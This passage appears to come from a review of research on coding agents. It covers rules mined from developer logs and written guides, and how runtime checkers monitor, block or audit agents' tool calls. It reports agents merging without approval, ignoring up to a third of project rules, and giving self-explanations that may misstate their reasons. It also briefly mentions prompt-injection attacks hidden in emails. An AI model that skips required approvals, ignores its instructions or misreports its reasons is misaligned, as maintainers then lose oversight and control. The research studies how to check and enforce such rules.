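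None of the seven lines is specific to Commitizen. A capable language model could probably have written them all from the words "issue reporter", without seeing a log. The unprinted constraints may have done more for the bot agent, which had its own varied log. But the issue reporter had by far the largest log of any role, so mining should have had the best chance of working there.

### Three test issues and ten readers

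Bala and colleagues ran the Commitizen application on three GitHub issues. It sent a request for a fuller README to the technical writer agent, which proposed a documentation task. It sent a request for a "hello world" function to the implementation agent, which planned a small code change and a pull request for review. It sent a report of a crash when uploading large CSV files to the bot agent, which planned to add labels and assign a maintainer as reviewer.

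Bala and colleagues count all three as correct and describe them as sanity checks, which is fair. The issues don't involve any of Commitizen's particular customs, so an application built without mining might have routed them just as well. The crash report also shows that the division of labour is unclear. The implementation agent is supposed to handle bug fixes and the issue reporter agent to suggest labels, but the application gave the report to neither.

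Ten people from one university (master's students, teaching assistants and PhD researchers) also rated the written specifications of four roles: issue reporter, feature developer, quality engineer and technical writer. They never saw an agent run. For each role, they scored five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Median |
| --- | --- |
| The specification makes clear what input the agent needs | 4 |
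| The agent's tasks are easy to identify | 4 |
| Working with the agent would take little effort | 4 |
| The specification would help in tracing the agent's mistakes | 3 |
| It is clear when the agent may act alone and when it must wait | 2 |

The median of 4 for the statement about little effort is hard to interpret because Bala and colleagues say they worded it negatively to catch careless answers, but the wording they print is positive.

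The low score for autonomy is the most relevant to ordering rules, because a rule such as "Wait for an approval before merging" limits autonomy. Bala and colleagues present the mined constraints as guardrails for their agents, yet participants were least sure about the agents' autonomy. They were particularly unsure about the technical writer, which scored 1.5, because they could not tell whether it would publish its changes or only draft them. Some also foresaw the feature developer and the quality engineer passing work back and forth endlessly, since neither specification makes clear when the work is good enough.

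The poor score doesn't show that mined rules fail to set clear limits, because three of the four roles had no informative rules. The issue reporter, the one role that had them, scored 2.5, slightly above the quality engineer's 2 and the technical writer's 1.5. This is at most a weak hint that constraints help, because the lead over the quality engineer is only half a point among ten readers and little in the issue reporter's instructions is recognisably mined.

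The missing experiment would compare two agents with the same language model and tools as they worked on the same issues. One would receive rules mined from the project, and the other would receive only a role title and the project's written guide. Maintainers who didn't know which agent was which would judge whether each had followed the project's way of working. Bala and colleagues did not compare any agent with one built without mining, so their study shows that the pipeline can produce a working application from a repository, but not whether mining makes the application better.

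Some of the defects look fixable. Bala and colleagues plan to allow overlapping roles, to test other projects with practising engineers, and to add records from code editors and CI, partly because an agent's tool calls are much finer-grained than commits. Matching identities and mining the log before splitting it would take less work and might recover review rules that the Commitizen run could not find.

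### Compiling agents' own traces

Agents' own runs are another source of workflows. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) turns repeated runs of the same task into a mostly fixed program, so that an agent doesn't have to rediscover the steps every time.

TraceCompiler treats order alone as weak evidence that one call depends on another. An agent may make one call before another because the later call needs the earlier one's result, or simply because one of them had to come first. TraceCompiler fixes the order only when the later call uses a value that nothing but the earlier call could have supplied. A payment request, for example, needs the access token that logging in returns.

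El Yadouni and Li tested this idea on 3,350 synthetic travel dialogues with known dependencies. Treating every pair of consecutive calls as a dependency was right 58% of the time, while a simplified, automatic version of their rule was right 93% of the time. Most of that accuracy came from choosing the most recent call that could have supplied the value. Choosing at random among the same candidates reduced accuracy to 40%. The test therefore supports following the data, but provides little evidence about whether the method can rule out other sources for a value.

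They also compiled a workflow for requesting money through the payment app Venmo, using a simulator of everyday apps. Three past runs had used 34 calls between them, and the compiled workflow needed 11. They tested it on each of the three cases, allowing it only the ways of finding a recipient that had appeared in the other two. Some hand-written code interpreted the requests. The workflow passed 15 of 21 checks. All six failures came from one case, whose recipient was missing from the Venmo friend list. The other two runs contained no other way to find a recipient, so the workflow stopped without requesting money. In another task, which used a to-do list to update a Spotify playlist, the traces did not show whether to add or remove the songs, so the compiler did not produce a workflow.

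PM4AA justifies a rule by how the project's contributors usually acted, while TraceCompiler requires one step to precede another only if the task is impossible otherwise. This makes TraceCompiler's rules safer to enforce, but it leaves out most workflow norms. For example, on an unprotected branch, Ben's merge doesn't use any value that Chloe's approval produced, so TraceCompiler would impose no order between the two. It can label a step as required by policy, but it orders steps only by the flow of data.

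Agents also have habits, and El Yadouni and Li acknowledge that they have not examined whether their traces from the app simulator, which all came from one agent, reflect the task or that agent's way of doing it. They first concluded that the Venmo task required two ways of finding a recipient, because the agent had used both. But the workflow succeeded in all three cases when they ran it with only one, a search of the phone's contacts. They could correct this mistake by rerunning the program, but rerunning it would not reveal whether Ben's team objects to unapproved merges.

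## The case for using mined rules to audit agents

Bala and colleagues put mined rules into an agent's specification, where a mistaken rule affects every run. If Ana's habit of commenting before a merge became a rule, for example, the agent would delay every merge until somebody commented. A more modest proposal is to leave the agent's instructions unchanged and compare its runs with the mined rules. A merge without a comment would then trigger an alert, and Chloe could review it, decide that nothing was wrong and delete the rule.

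An auditor needs less from a mined rule than the builder of an agent does. The rule only has to pick out runs that are more likely than others to contain a problem, even if it isn't a norm, because a person supplies the judgement that the log lacks.

Researchers have built and tested the part of this proposal that checks agents against rules. Their rules come from reference runs, written policies, recorded attacks and agents' own past behaviour, but none come from developers' process logs.

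### Checking after a run and before each action

The simplest audit takes place after the run ends, when the checker has the complete trace and can evaluate any rule on it. Suppose Ben's team asks an agent to fix a bug in the shop's search page and gives it permission to merge. Mining the team's log has produced two rules, precedence(approve, merge) and precedence(pass CI, merge). The invented run below has six events.

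| Step | Event | Who | Approval before merge | Passing CI before merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | edit file | agent | no breach so far | no breach so far |
| 2 | push commit | agent | no breach so far | no breach so far |
| 3 | open pull request | agent | no breach so far | no breach so far |
| 4 | pass CI | CI server | no breach so far | satisfied for good |
| 5 | merge | agent | broken for good | satisfied for good |
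| 6 | approve | Chloe | broken for good | satisfied for good |

The checker looks for breaches by searching the events before each merge. The only merge is at step 5. Step 4 is a passing CI run, so the CI rule holds. Steps 1 to 4 contain no approval, so the approval rule fails at step 5. Chloe's approval at step 6 doesn't change this because it came after the merge. A program that only counted events would miss the breach, since it would find one approval and one merge.

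The agent produced only four of the six events. The CI result and the approval are in the platform's records, so an auditor who has only the agent's trajectory can't check either rule reliably.

A checker can also test each action before the agent carries it out, by adding the proposed call to the events so far and evaluating the rules on the result. When the agent proposes to merge, the trace becomes ⟨edit file, push commit, open pull request, pass CI, merge⟩, which breaks the approval rule. Computer scientists call this trace a bad prefix because every continuation of it also breaks the rule. New events go at the end of the trace, and the approval must come before the merge.

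A response rule has no bad prefix, so the checker must wait until the run ends to report a breach. If the team's log also yielded response(merge, close issue), a "close issue" event at the end of the run would satisfy that rule, whatever had happened before. But if the rule set a deadline of three actions after the merge, the checker could report a breach as soon as the third action passed with the issue still open.

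*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which lists any unfinished obligations when a session ends and asks the agent to complete them. For coding agents, the end of the session may be too early to judge whether an obligation was met, because the agent may stop on Monday and a developer may close the issue on Tuesday. An auditor should therefore wait until work on the issue has finished, which may be days after the agent's last tool call.

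ContrAgent uses the same checker during and after a run. Xiao and colleagues prove that the two uses agree for any rule whose every breach has a bad prefix, meaning an opening part of the trace that no later step can repair. For such a rule, a finished trace fails exactly when the checker would have found a breach during the run. A team can therefore try a precedence rule on old runs and see how many useful alerts it produces before deciding whether to check it live.

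### AgentLTL: warnings, forced stops and training

Live checking also requires deciding what to do when a proposed action breaks a rule. Elkoussy and Perez tested two responses with AgentLTL, and their experiments provide the most detailed evidence of the drawbacks.

AgentLTL treats a run as a list of tool calls, each with a name, arguments, a result and a position. A rule can test whether the agent called a tool, how often, with which arguments, and before or after which other tool. It can combine these tests with "always", "eventually" and "until", as Declare does, and it can range over the values in the trace, so a user can require the agent to write back every file it has read.

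AgentLTL's Before and Declare's precedence have similar names but different meanings. Before(approve, merge) is true only if both events happen and the first approval comes before the first merge. An agent that leaves its pull request for Ben to merge would break this rule but satisfy Declare's precedence. To express precedence in AgentLTL, the user has to write that either the agent never merges or Before(approve, merge) holds.

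AgentLTL summarises a run in a compliance score between 0 and 1:

compliance = 1 − (total weight of violated constraints) / (total weight of all constraints)

The agent in the six-event run broke the approval rule but not the CI rule, so its score depends on how the team weights the two. Equal weights give a score of 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, while a weight of 3 for the approval rule and 1 for the CI rule gives 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. AgentLTL also reports the result for each constraint, which is more useful to a reviewer who wants to find the breach.

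Elkoussy and Perez generated the constraints for their benchmark automatically. A Python program carries out each task correctly and records its calls, and AgentLTL turns this reference trace into constraints. In one task, the agent gets a list of numbers, passes each even number to one tool and each odd number to another, and adds up the results. The list in their example had only even numbers, so the constraints forbid the tool for odd numbers. Other constraints fix the overall sequence, the order of particular pairs of calls, the number of calls and the arguments. The constraints on sequence, pairs and counts carry about 73% of the weight, so that an early arithmetic error doesn't ruin the score.

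The benchmark has twelve templates of this kind, with loops, branches or both. The tools have names such as "tool_a" and do simple arithmetic, and a correct run takes 2 to 50 calls. Seven models each completed 360 runs in three settings. In the first, AgentLTL only scored the finished run. In the second, it blocked an offending call and sent a warning, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third, it blocked offending calls and ended the run after three violations of the same constraint.

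| Model | Compliance: scored only | Compliance: warnings | Compliance: forced stops | Right answers: scored only | Right answers: warnings | Right answers: forced stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
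| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 83% | 77% | 60% |

Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models but reduced the share of right answers for five of the seven. The average share of right answers rose by about two percentage points only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Forced stops led to lower compliance than warnings for six models, and to fewer right answers than no intervention for all seven. Elkoussy and Perez explain that an agent can't recover from a mistake once its run has ended. They also warn that stopping an agent halfway through a real procedure can leave the system in an inconsistent state.

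Compliance also did not reliably predict whether a model's answer was right. Without intervention, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 94% of the time with a compliance of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B was right 43% of the time with a higher compliance of 0.874. An auditor who ranked these two models by compliance would put the less accurate one first.

The number of warnings would be a problem for human reviewers. AgentLTL intervened about 135,000 times in the 2,520 runs with warnings, an average of roughly 54 per run, though one weak model, Gemma-4-26B, accounted for around 70% of these interventions. An agent can respond to a warning in a second or two, but a reviewer is unlikely to read 54 alerts about each run.

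Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on 300 short tasks. Half of the reward was for compliance, a quarter for the right answer, and a quarter for similarity to the reference trace. On 39 test tasks with patterns that were not in the training set, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. On another 39 tasks, with patterns from training but new tool names, accuracy rose from 23.1% to 61.5%. Accuracy on one pattern with nested loops fell from 85.7% to 14.3%, though only seven test tasks used it.

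These large gains suggest that the model learned more than particular sequences of tool names. But the reward combined three components, so the experiment doesn't show how much the ordering constraints contributed. Training on the rules also makes them less useful for auditing, because an agent trained to satisfy them will tend to pass an audit that uses them, whether or not its work has improved in other ways.

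None of AgentLTL's rules were mined from developers' behaviour. Each reference trace shows one correct way to do one task, whereas a developers' log contains many ways, some of them careless. Elkoussy and Perez expect domain experts to write the rules in real deployments, and they caution that following a harmful procedure perfectly doesn't make it safe. Their results are good evidence that software can check and enforce precise ordering rules on agents, but don't show whether mined rules are worth checking.

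### Unusual for this agent, or against a rule

Some auditing tools compare an agent's behavior with its own past runs. An alert then means the agent did something it rarely does, which is different from breaking a rule.

In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) at the business software company SAP show both kinds of check on one log. They convert agents' activity into a standard event-log format so that existing process mining tools can read it. Each conversation becomes a case, and its events include the user's prompt, calls to the language model, tool calls and handovers between agents. Events also include details such as cost and any recorded reasoning.

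The test system was a simulated coffee shop with four agents, which took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled complaints. Eighteen practitioners used it for an hour and produced 371 cases, including some failures that the researchers had deliberately caused. Conformance checking against a specification showed, for example, that the agent taking orders had skipped the required step of calculating the total.

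Vu and colleagues separately compared the paths that agents took through similar orders. In 13 cases the barista agent estimated the preparation time before making the drink, and in 4 it made the drink without an estimate. A miner given only these 17 cases would assign precedence(estimate, prepare) a confidence of 13/17, or 0.76. The four cases without an estimate are unusual but not necessarily mistakes. The agent may have skipped a needless step for a simple espresso or forgotten a step that customers rely on.

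The practitioners found the unusual paths more interesting than the breaches. When asked which views were most valuable, 78% chose the comparison of paths and 44% chose compliance. This suggests some demand for the kind of alert a mined rule produces. However, Vu and colleagues collected these opinions just after a guided session with the dashboards and didn't test whether anyone made better decisions.

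In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used twelve public collections of agent runs, including failed runs, to model what agents usually do. Each model is essentially a directly-follows graph with one state for each activity plus a starting state, and it keeps nearly all the transitions that occurred in the runs. The graphs had 7 to 43 states, yet they allowed at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs from the same collections.

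That high figure makes it hard to find failures by looking for disallowed steps. Failed runs also consisted mostly of allowed steps, so the share of allowed steps predicted failure no better than chance. Cho and colleagues did much better by training a classifier on further details, such as how often the agent visited each state and how improbable its transitions were. For SWE-agent, a coding agent that works on GitHub issues, the classifier ranked a random failed run above a random successful one about 80% of the time.

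These graphs can't replace ordering rules, because a state records only the latest activity. Suppose past runs include ⟨approve, comment, merge⟩ and the agent now produces ⟨comment, merge⟩. Both runs are in the state "comment" just before the merge, so a graph that allows the merge in one must allow it in the other. Precedence(approve, merge) allows it only in the first run, because the rule requires an approval at some point before the merge.

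The rules in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) are at the other end of the range and state exactly what the agent may do. The paper's system, Agent-C, checks each proposed tool call with a solver. This program determines whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call and has the language model generate another.

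Agent-C's rules can include conditions on the data. For example, a rule can let a shop's agent look up an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. A rule can also query the systems behind the tools, for example to check which card paid for an order before the agent sends a refund. Ben's team could use the same mechanism to check whether Chloe approved the exact commit the agent is about to merge. This would catch a commit pushed after her approval, which Declare's plain precedence rule lets through.

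Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. It raised the share of tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, followed the policies from 93% to 100% for retail and from 70% to 100% for airlines. A checker that rejects every breach should produce perfect conformance, so this result mainly shows that the software works. The share of tasks completed within policy also rose, from 76.5% to 80.5% for retail and from 42.0% to 43.5% for airlines. Part of that increase may come from the definition of success, which excluded tasks completed in breach of policy. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the checks lengthened ordinary tasks by about 44%.

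These rules come from the shops' and airlines' written policies, so breaking one violates policy by definition. A rule mined from developers' logs has less authority, since it describes what people on the project usually did.

| Standard for the audit | What an alert means | What the audit misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the agent's past runs | the agent seldom does this | a fault that the agent commits every time |
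| rules mined from developers' logs | developers seldom did this | a fault that developers often commit too |
| rules from a written policy | the agent broke a stated rule | anything nobody wrote down |

If an agent merges without review in every run, comparing it with its own past runs would show nothing unusual. Rules mined from the logs of Ben's team would flag it immediately, which is the best argument for taking the standard from people's logs rather than the agent's.

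### How many alerts would be right

Because a mined rule describes usual practice, acceptable work will sometimes break it. Suppose 2% of an agent's 1,000 changes are bad, and a mined rule flags 80% of the bad changes and 10% of the acceptable ones.

| | Bad changes | Acceptable changes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

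Only 16 of the 114 alerts (about 14%) are correct. The figures are invented, but a 10% false-alarm rate isn't a pessimistic assumption. If a rule has a confidence of 0.90, the developers broke it in a tenth of the logged cases where it applied. If most of those breaches were harmless and the agent breaks the rule about as often, the false-alarm rate will be similar.

The alerts are still useful. A reviewer who reads all 114 finds 16 bad changes, while one who checks 114 changes at random would find about two. Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each takes 19 hours, which could be worthwhile for software that handles payments but too long for an internal dashboard. Blocking every change that broke the rule would hold up 98 acceptable changes to stop 16 bad ones, which is a reason to use the rule for auditing rather than enforcement.

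More rules would add false alarms. If 10% of acceptable changes broke each of ten rules, independently of the others, about 65% of acceptable changes would break at least one. That would produce roughly 640 false alarms, so even if the rules caught all 20 bad changes, only about 3% of the flagged changes would be bad.

Keeping only very reliable rules would help. If only 1% of acceptable changes broke a rule, about 62% of its alerts would be correct. However, rules that developers almost never break often come from technical gates such as branch protection. Those gates would also stop the agent, so an audit would have no violations to find.

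The share of correct alerts also depends heavily on how common failure is, which makes published figures easy to misread. Cho and colleagues built a monitor that flags SWE-agent runs when the agent keeps cycling through the same activities. Its alerts were right 85.9% of the time, but 84.3% of all the runs failed, so flagging every run would have been right almost as often. The monitor caught 95.5% of the failures, and together these figures imply that it also flagged about 84% of the successful runs. If only 2% of runs failed, about 2% of the same monitor's alerts would be right. The invented ordering rule separates good work from bad much better, even though only 14% of its alerts are right.

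A team should therefore measure how often acceptable work breaks each rule before it relies on the alerts. Xiao and colleagues did this for rules based on explicit operating procedures in seven customer-service settings. They replayed runs from 23 models. For 19 of the models, fewer than 1% of safe runs triggered a false alarm, and the highest rate for any model was 4.5%. Precise rules can evidently keep false alarms rare, but a rule taken from a written source can still produce unhelpful alerts. On another benchmark, 97% to 99% of the successful runs of Claude 3.7, an older model, broke a rule against messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. An alert that appears on nearly every successful run can't help a reviewer choose which runs to read.

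Mined rules have to be tested on runs that weren't used to mine them. Xiao and colleagues also mined rules from recorded attacks that hid text in emails and search results to misdirect an agent. Without these rules, ContrAgent reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. With them, the rate fell to 1.7%, but the researchers tested the rules on the same attacks they had mined them from. They rightly present this result as a diagnostic, since it doesn't show how the rules would perform against a new attack.

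### What a reviewer should make of an alert

Chloe would learn from an alert about the search-page run that the agent merged the change before she approved it. She would still need to find out whether the merge was a mistake. Ben might have told the agent to merge at once because customers couldn't find any products.

In *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (2026), Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, argue that reviewers should use agents' trajectories to find the decisions that deserve attention. Their paper presents no experiment, but in several industrial projects they saw agents work from wrong assumptions, leave functions unfinished and depart from agreed designs. Reading every step of every run is impractical, and the finished code may not show which assumption caused a problem.

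One of the projects migrates more than a million lines of code from COBOL, an old programming language, to Java. If the new program behaves differently from the old one, the agent's record may show which parts of the old code it looked up before writing the new version. The agent could have overlooked the relevant behaviour, misunderstood it, or understood it but made a coding error. Ullrich and colleagues stress that the record alone isn't enough to tell which of these competing explanations is correct. The remedy depends on the cause, since a clearer specification won't help an agent that never looked at the relevant code.

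The same caution applies to the agent's explanations of its own behaviour. The trajectory might include a note that such a small fix didn't need review, but the note may not accurately explain why the agent merged it. Chloe also needs evidence from outside the run, such as Ben's instruction, the change itself and the effect on the shop.

Ullrich and colleagues suggest several criteria for choosing what to examine: the possible harm, how much of the system a decision affects, how weak the supporting evidence is, how hard the decision would be to undo, and how much work an independent check would take. These would help a team sort through 114 alerts. The team should review an unapproved change to the payment code before an unapproved spelling correction, though both break the same rule. The researchers leave open how to weigh the criteria against each other.

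Runs without alerts need some checking too. An agent may misread the bug report, write code based on that misreading, and then write tests that contain the same error. CI passes, Chloe glances at the green tick and approves, and the agent merges the change. The trace satisfies both of the team's rules, so this would be one of the four bad changes that the audit missed.

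## The case for starting from written rules and human review

Chloe has to find out whether anybody minds when an agent breaks a mined rule, but the team has already settled that for the rules in its contributing guide. Sceptics of mining would therefore take an agent's rules from contribution guides, configuration and instruction files, and use the project's history only as supporting evidence.

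Suppose the guide in Ben's repository contains the rule "Changes to the payment code need an approval before merging, except reverts." The rule has a defined scope and an explicit exception. Git records who added it, so a newcomer who is unsure what counts as payment code knows whom to ask. It also has authority, because the maintainers accepted it into the repository and can cite it when they refuse a merge.

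No one wrote or authorized the mined rule "no merge without an earlier approval", which has a confidence of 0.95, and its scope depends on what the analyst put in the log. An agent can't tell from the confidence figure whether the 2 unapproved merges out of 40 were permitted reverts, mistakes or the custom in some other part of the code. A log of 4,000 merges would make the estimate more precise, but the analyst still wouldn't know whether the unapproved 5% were faults.

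### Rules with a scope, a condition and an exception

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, describe RepoNorm, a program that collects a repository's norms before an agent starts any task. They use "norm" broadly, to include conventions in the source code that nobody may ever have defended. RepoNorm stores each norm as a record with four parts:

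n = (r, s, c, e)

Here r is the required behaviour, s is the set of files it applies to, c is the condition that activates it, and e is the exception, if any. The table uses this format for the invented sentence from Ben's guide and for two examples from He et al.

| Part | Payment code | New tests | Empty input in Jinja |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | get an approval before merging | use pytest, a testing tool | return the configured "undefined" value |
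| Scope | payment code | files under tests/ | filters that select one element |
| Condition | when merging a change | when adding new tests | when the input is empty |
| Exception | reverts | none | none recorded |

The condition serves the same function as the activation of a Declare rule. Declare's standard templates don't include scopes or exceptions, so a process miner would have to express those by filtering the log first.

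RepoNorm finds written norms by scanning the repository for documentation, instructions, configuration and CI workflows. A language model drafts the four-part records, and the program confirms that each quotation occurs in the source. A separate model call then checks that the source supports the whole record. For example, "For new tests, use pytest" supports the record in the table, but not a rule that developers must convert every existing test. The same check separates requirements from recommendations and plain descriptions. RepoNorm doesn't treat a step in one CI workflow as a requirement for the whole repository.

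### Unwritten conventions and counterexamples

RepoNorm also tries to infer conventions that exist only in the code. He and colleagues illustrate the method with Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. Its filters are small functions that a template applies to data. The filter "first" returns the first element of a list, and "random" returns a random one. If the list is empty, both return an "undefined" value that the user can configure.

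From these two cases, a language model proposes that every filter which turns a list into a single value returns "undefined" for an empty list. RepoNorm then lists all the functions in the file, inspects all or a sample of them, and labels each one it inspects as support, a counterexample, irrelevant or unclear. The filters "first", "last", "random", "min" and "max" support the proposal, but RepoNorm doesn't treat "min" and "max" as independent support because they share a helper function. The filters "sum" and "join" are counterexamples because "sum" normally returns zero for an empty list and "join" returns an empty string.

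A miner that scored this proposal by frequency would give it a confidence of 5/7, or 0.71. It would discard the rule at a cut-off of 0.85, and at 0.5 it would keep the rule even though it is wrong about "sum" and "join". RepoNorm identifies what the counterexamples have in common. "Sum" and "join" combine all the elements, while the other five select one, so RepoNorm narrows the rule to filters that select an element and checks it again. It allows only one revision at this stage.

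Process miners could treat ordering rules in the same way. If a bot that updates version numbers made both unapproved merges in Ben's repository, the rule "changes written by people need an approval before merging" would hold every time. But narrowing the rule needs a justification other than the better score, because an analyst could also reach a confidence of 1 by excluding the two dates when the unapproved merges happened. Someone who knows the project can judge whether an exception is sensible or arbitrary.

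RepoNorm grades each accepted norm by its authority. A norm is "required" if a document states it as a requirement or the configuration enforces it, "recommended" if a document states it as advice, and "observed" if only the code supports it. The Jinja rule is "observed", and would remain so even if a hundred filters followed it.

Git history has a smaller role. RepoNorm uses it to answer specific questions about a norm it is already considering. For example, the history shows that Jinja's developers kept the empty-list behaviour when they moved the asynchronous versions of the filters into the same file as the ordinary ones, which supports the rule. But history alone can't settle whether a norm holds. Under its policy, RepoNorm accepts a norm only if the current files support it and rejects one only if they contain counterevidence.

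This policy makes sense for coding conventions, because the current code shows whether developers still follow them, but it would exclude nearly every unwritten ordering rule. No source file shows whether Chloe approved a change before Ben merged it, so RepoNorm could accept the approval rule only if somebody had written it down or configured a gate to enforce it. The only evidence of an unwritten ordering rule is in the history. He and colleagues' policy therefore assumes the sceptics' answer for such rules without providing evidence for it.

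### What RepoNorm changed

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 programming tasks from six Python repositories. With each of three models, the agent attempted every task once without extra guidance, once with documentation generated by a tool called CodeWiki, and once with RepoNorm's norms. To score compliance, the researchers compiled 160 reference norms with help from language models but without looking at RepoNorm's output. "Contribution compliance" in the table covers tests, documentation, changelog entries, annotations in the code, style and type declarations.

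| Model | Contribution compliance: no guidance | Contribution compliance: RepoNorm | Passed all functional tests: no guidance | Passed all functional tests: RepoNorm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.82% | 49.19% | 59.50% | 68.60% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.15% | 43.39% | 44.63% | 52.07% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.28% | 33.28% | 30.58% | 36.36% |

Contribution compliance rose by 8 to 15 percentage points. CodeWiki's documentation changed it by less than 3 points in either direction, which suggests that the agents benefited from seeing their obligations stated, not merely from having more to read. In one task without guidance, an agent extended a Jinja filter and passed all 171 functional checks but did not add the changelog entry that Jinja's guide requires, an omission that functional tests would not catch.

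The functional gains were not statistically significant for any model. RepoNorm also increased the agents' token use by about a third. Even with RepoNorm, only 10 of the 121 solutions from DeepSeek's agent passed every functional test and every applicable norm check, compared with 4 without guidance.

RepoNorm's norms were mostly accurate but far from complete. A language model, GPT-6-Astra, judged 258 of 300 sampled norms correct, a precision of 86%. Two people independently checked 140 entries and agreed on 126, and the model gave the same verdict on 114 of those. But RepoNorm fully captured only 35 of the 160 reference norms and partly captured another 28.

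RepoNorm's norms mostly concern code and the artefacts that must accompany it. He and colleagues sort the reference norms into eleven categories, such as changelogs, dependencies and public interfaces, and none covers the order of work. To satisfy a norm about tests, for instance, an agent must deliver passing tests, but it may write them before or after the fix. The experiment shows that explicit guidance can make agents' contributions more complete, but it doesn't test whether this method can recover workflow norms.

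It also did not test human review. RepoNorm has a web page where developers can accept or reject uncertain norms, but in the experiment a language model did this job. Adding the norms it accepted raised the number of fully covered reference norms from 35 to 84 but lowered precision to about 75%. The model added roughly 300 norms for each version of a repository. A person taking two minutes to review each would need about ten hours, plus time for the candidates they rejected.

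### How often agents obey written rules

A written rule helps only if the agent finds and follows it. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested both steps in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* with a benchmark called SWE-CC. A language model extracted 1,759 rules from the developer documentation of 12 open-source Python projects, and the researchers kept the 823 that were mandatory and that a program could check. A model then wrote a small checker for each rule. Two software engineers inspected 150 of these checkers and accepted about 87%, weighted by project size.

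Each checker has a precondition, which decides whether the rule applies, and a test of the required behaviour. If the precondition is never met, the rule counts as inapplicable rather than satisfied, so an agent gets no credit for a rule it never had to follow.

Dang and colleagues ran four models in two agent frameworks, for a total of 8,000 runs. The agents had to fix 500 bugs and package each fix as a pull request. In one setting, the prompt contained a link to the project's documentation and an instruction to read it. In the other, a local file listed the rules.

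| | Link to the documentation | Rules in a local file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that tried to open the rules | 28.9% | 91.6% |
| Applicable rules the agents followed | 56.9% | 65.7% |

When agents were given only a link to the rules, they broke 43.1% of those that applied. They rarely looked for the rules, and only 12.6% of runs retrieved any of the text. Even when nearly every run opened the file, agents still broke about a third of the applicable rules, a reduction of less than a quarter. The models were not the strongest available in late 2026, and stronger ones may break fewer rules.

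Agents followed 57% of the rules although only one run in eight had retrieved any, so most of that compliance must have come from general habits rather than from reading the rules. Agents did best on rules of language and framework style, following about 84% of them in either framework when given only a link. General habits fail where projects differ. The rules of Django, a web framework, call for commit messages in the past tense with a full stop at the end, while most projects prefer the opposite. Django's rules also require an issue number in the message, which the rules of Flask, another web framework, forbid. Only 12 of the 823 rules closely resembled a rule in another project.

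For ordering rules, the most relevant finding is that 50.3% of the violations in successful runs were in the agent's trajectory and not in the final files. Dang and colleagues give the example of a rule to run the test suite before committing. Only 73 of the 823 rules need the trajectory to check, so about 9% of the rules accounted for half of these violations. However, this group also includes rules about disclosing how the work was produced. The results by category imply that policies on AI-assisted contributions accounted for about 39% of all violations when agents had only a link. Many of the violations in the trajectory may therefore be missing disclosures, and the 50.3% doesn't measure how often agents did things in the wrong order.

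Unlike mining, written rules can also set norms for behavior too new to appear in past logs. Eleven of the 12 projects had policies on AI-assisted contributions. Logs from before developers used coding agents contain no examples of disclosing their use, so an algorithm could not have learned a disclosure rule from them.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied agents' work in real projects instead. They matched 621 versions of instruction files to 6,541 commits agents made in 268 repositories while those versions were in force. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files and classed 6,552 of them as explicit, concrete and checkable from the files in a commit. The researchers obtained a checking script for 4,123 of these, and 2,053 applied to at least one commit.

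On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. But they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never. This split is partly because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit and could only score 0% or 100%, but it persisted among instructions that applied to at least five commits. A team that spot-checks a few instructions and finds them all followed could therefore easily miss others that its agent always ignores.

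The 59.8% is only a rough estimate. One of the researchers inspected 94 of the scripts and found that 27 did not correctly implement the instruction. Some treated an example in the file as a literal requirement, which understates compliance. Many scripts also reported compliance whenever they found nothing relevant, which overstates it. Voria and colleagues also couldn't observe what the agents would have done without the instruction.

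Most rules about the order of steps were not scored. "Run the linter before committing" is clear, but the commit looks the same whether or not the agent ran the linter (a program that checks code for errors and style). Instructions on the development process, such as branching and the format of commits, had an average compliance of 34.0%, the lowest of any category with at least 50 scored instructions. The difference from other categories was no longer significant when the researchers required at least three applicable commits, which left only 14 instructions in the category.

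None of this favours mined rules over written ones. If Ben's team mined the approval rule and put it in AGENTS.md, the agent could ignore it just as easily. If agents ignore rules, that is a reason to add gates or audits, wherever the rules came from. Voria and colleagues tentatively suggest moving workflow conventions out of prose and into branch protection, CI configuration or scripts that run at each commit.

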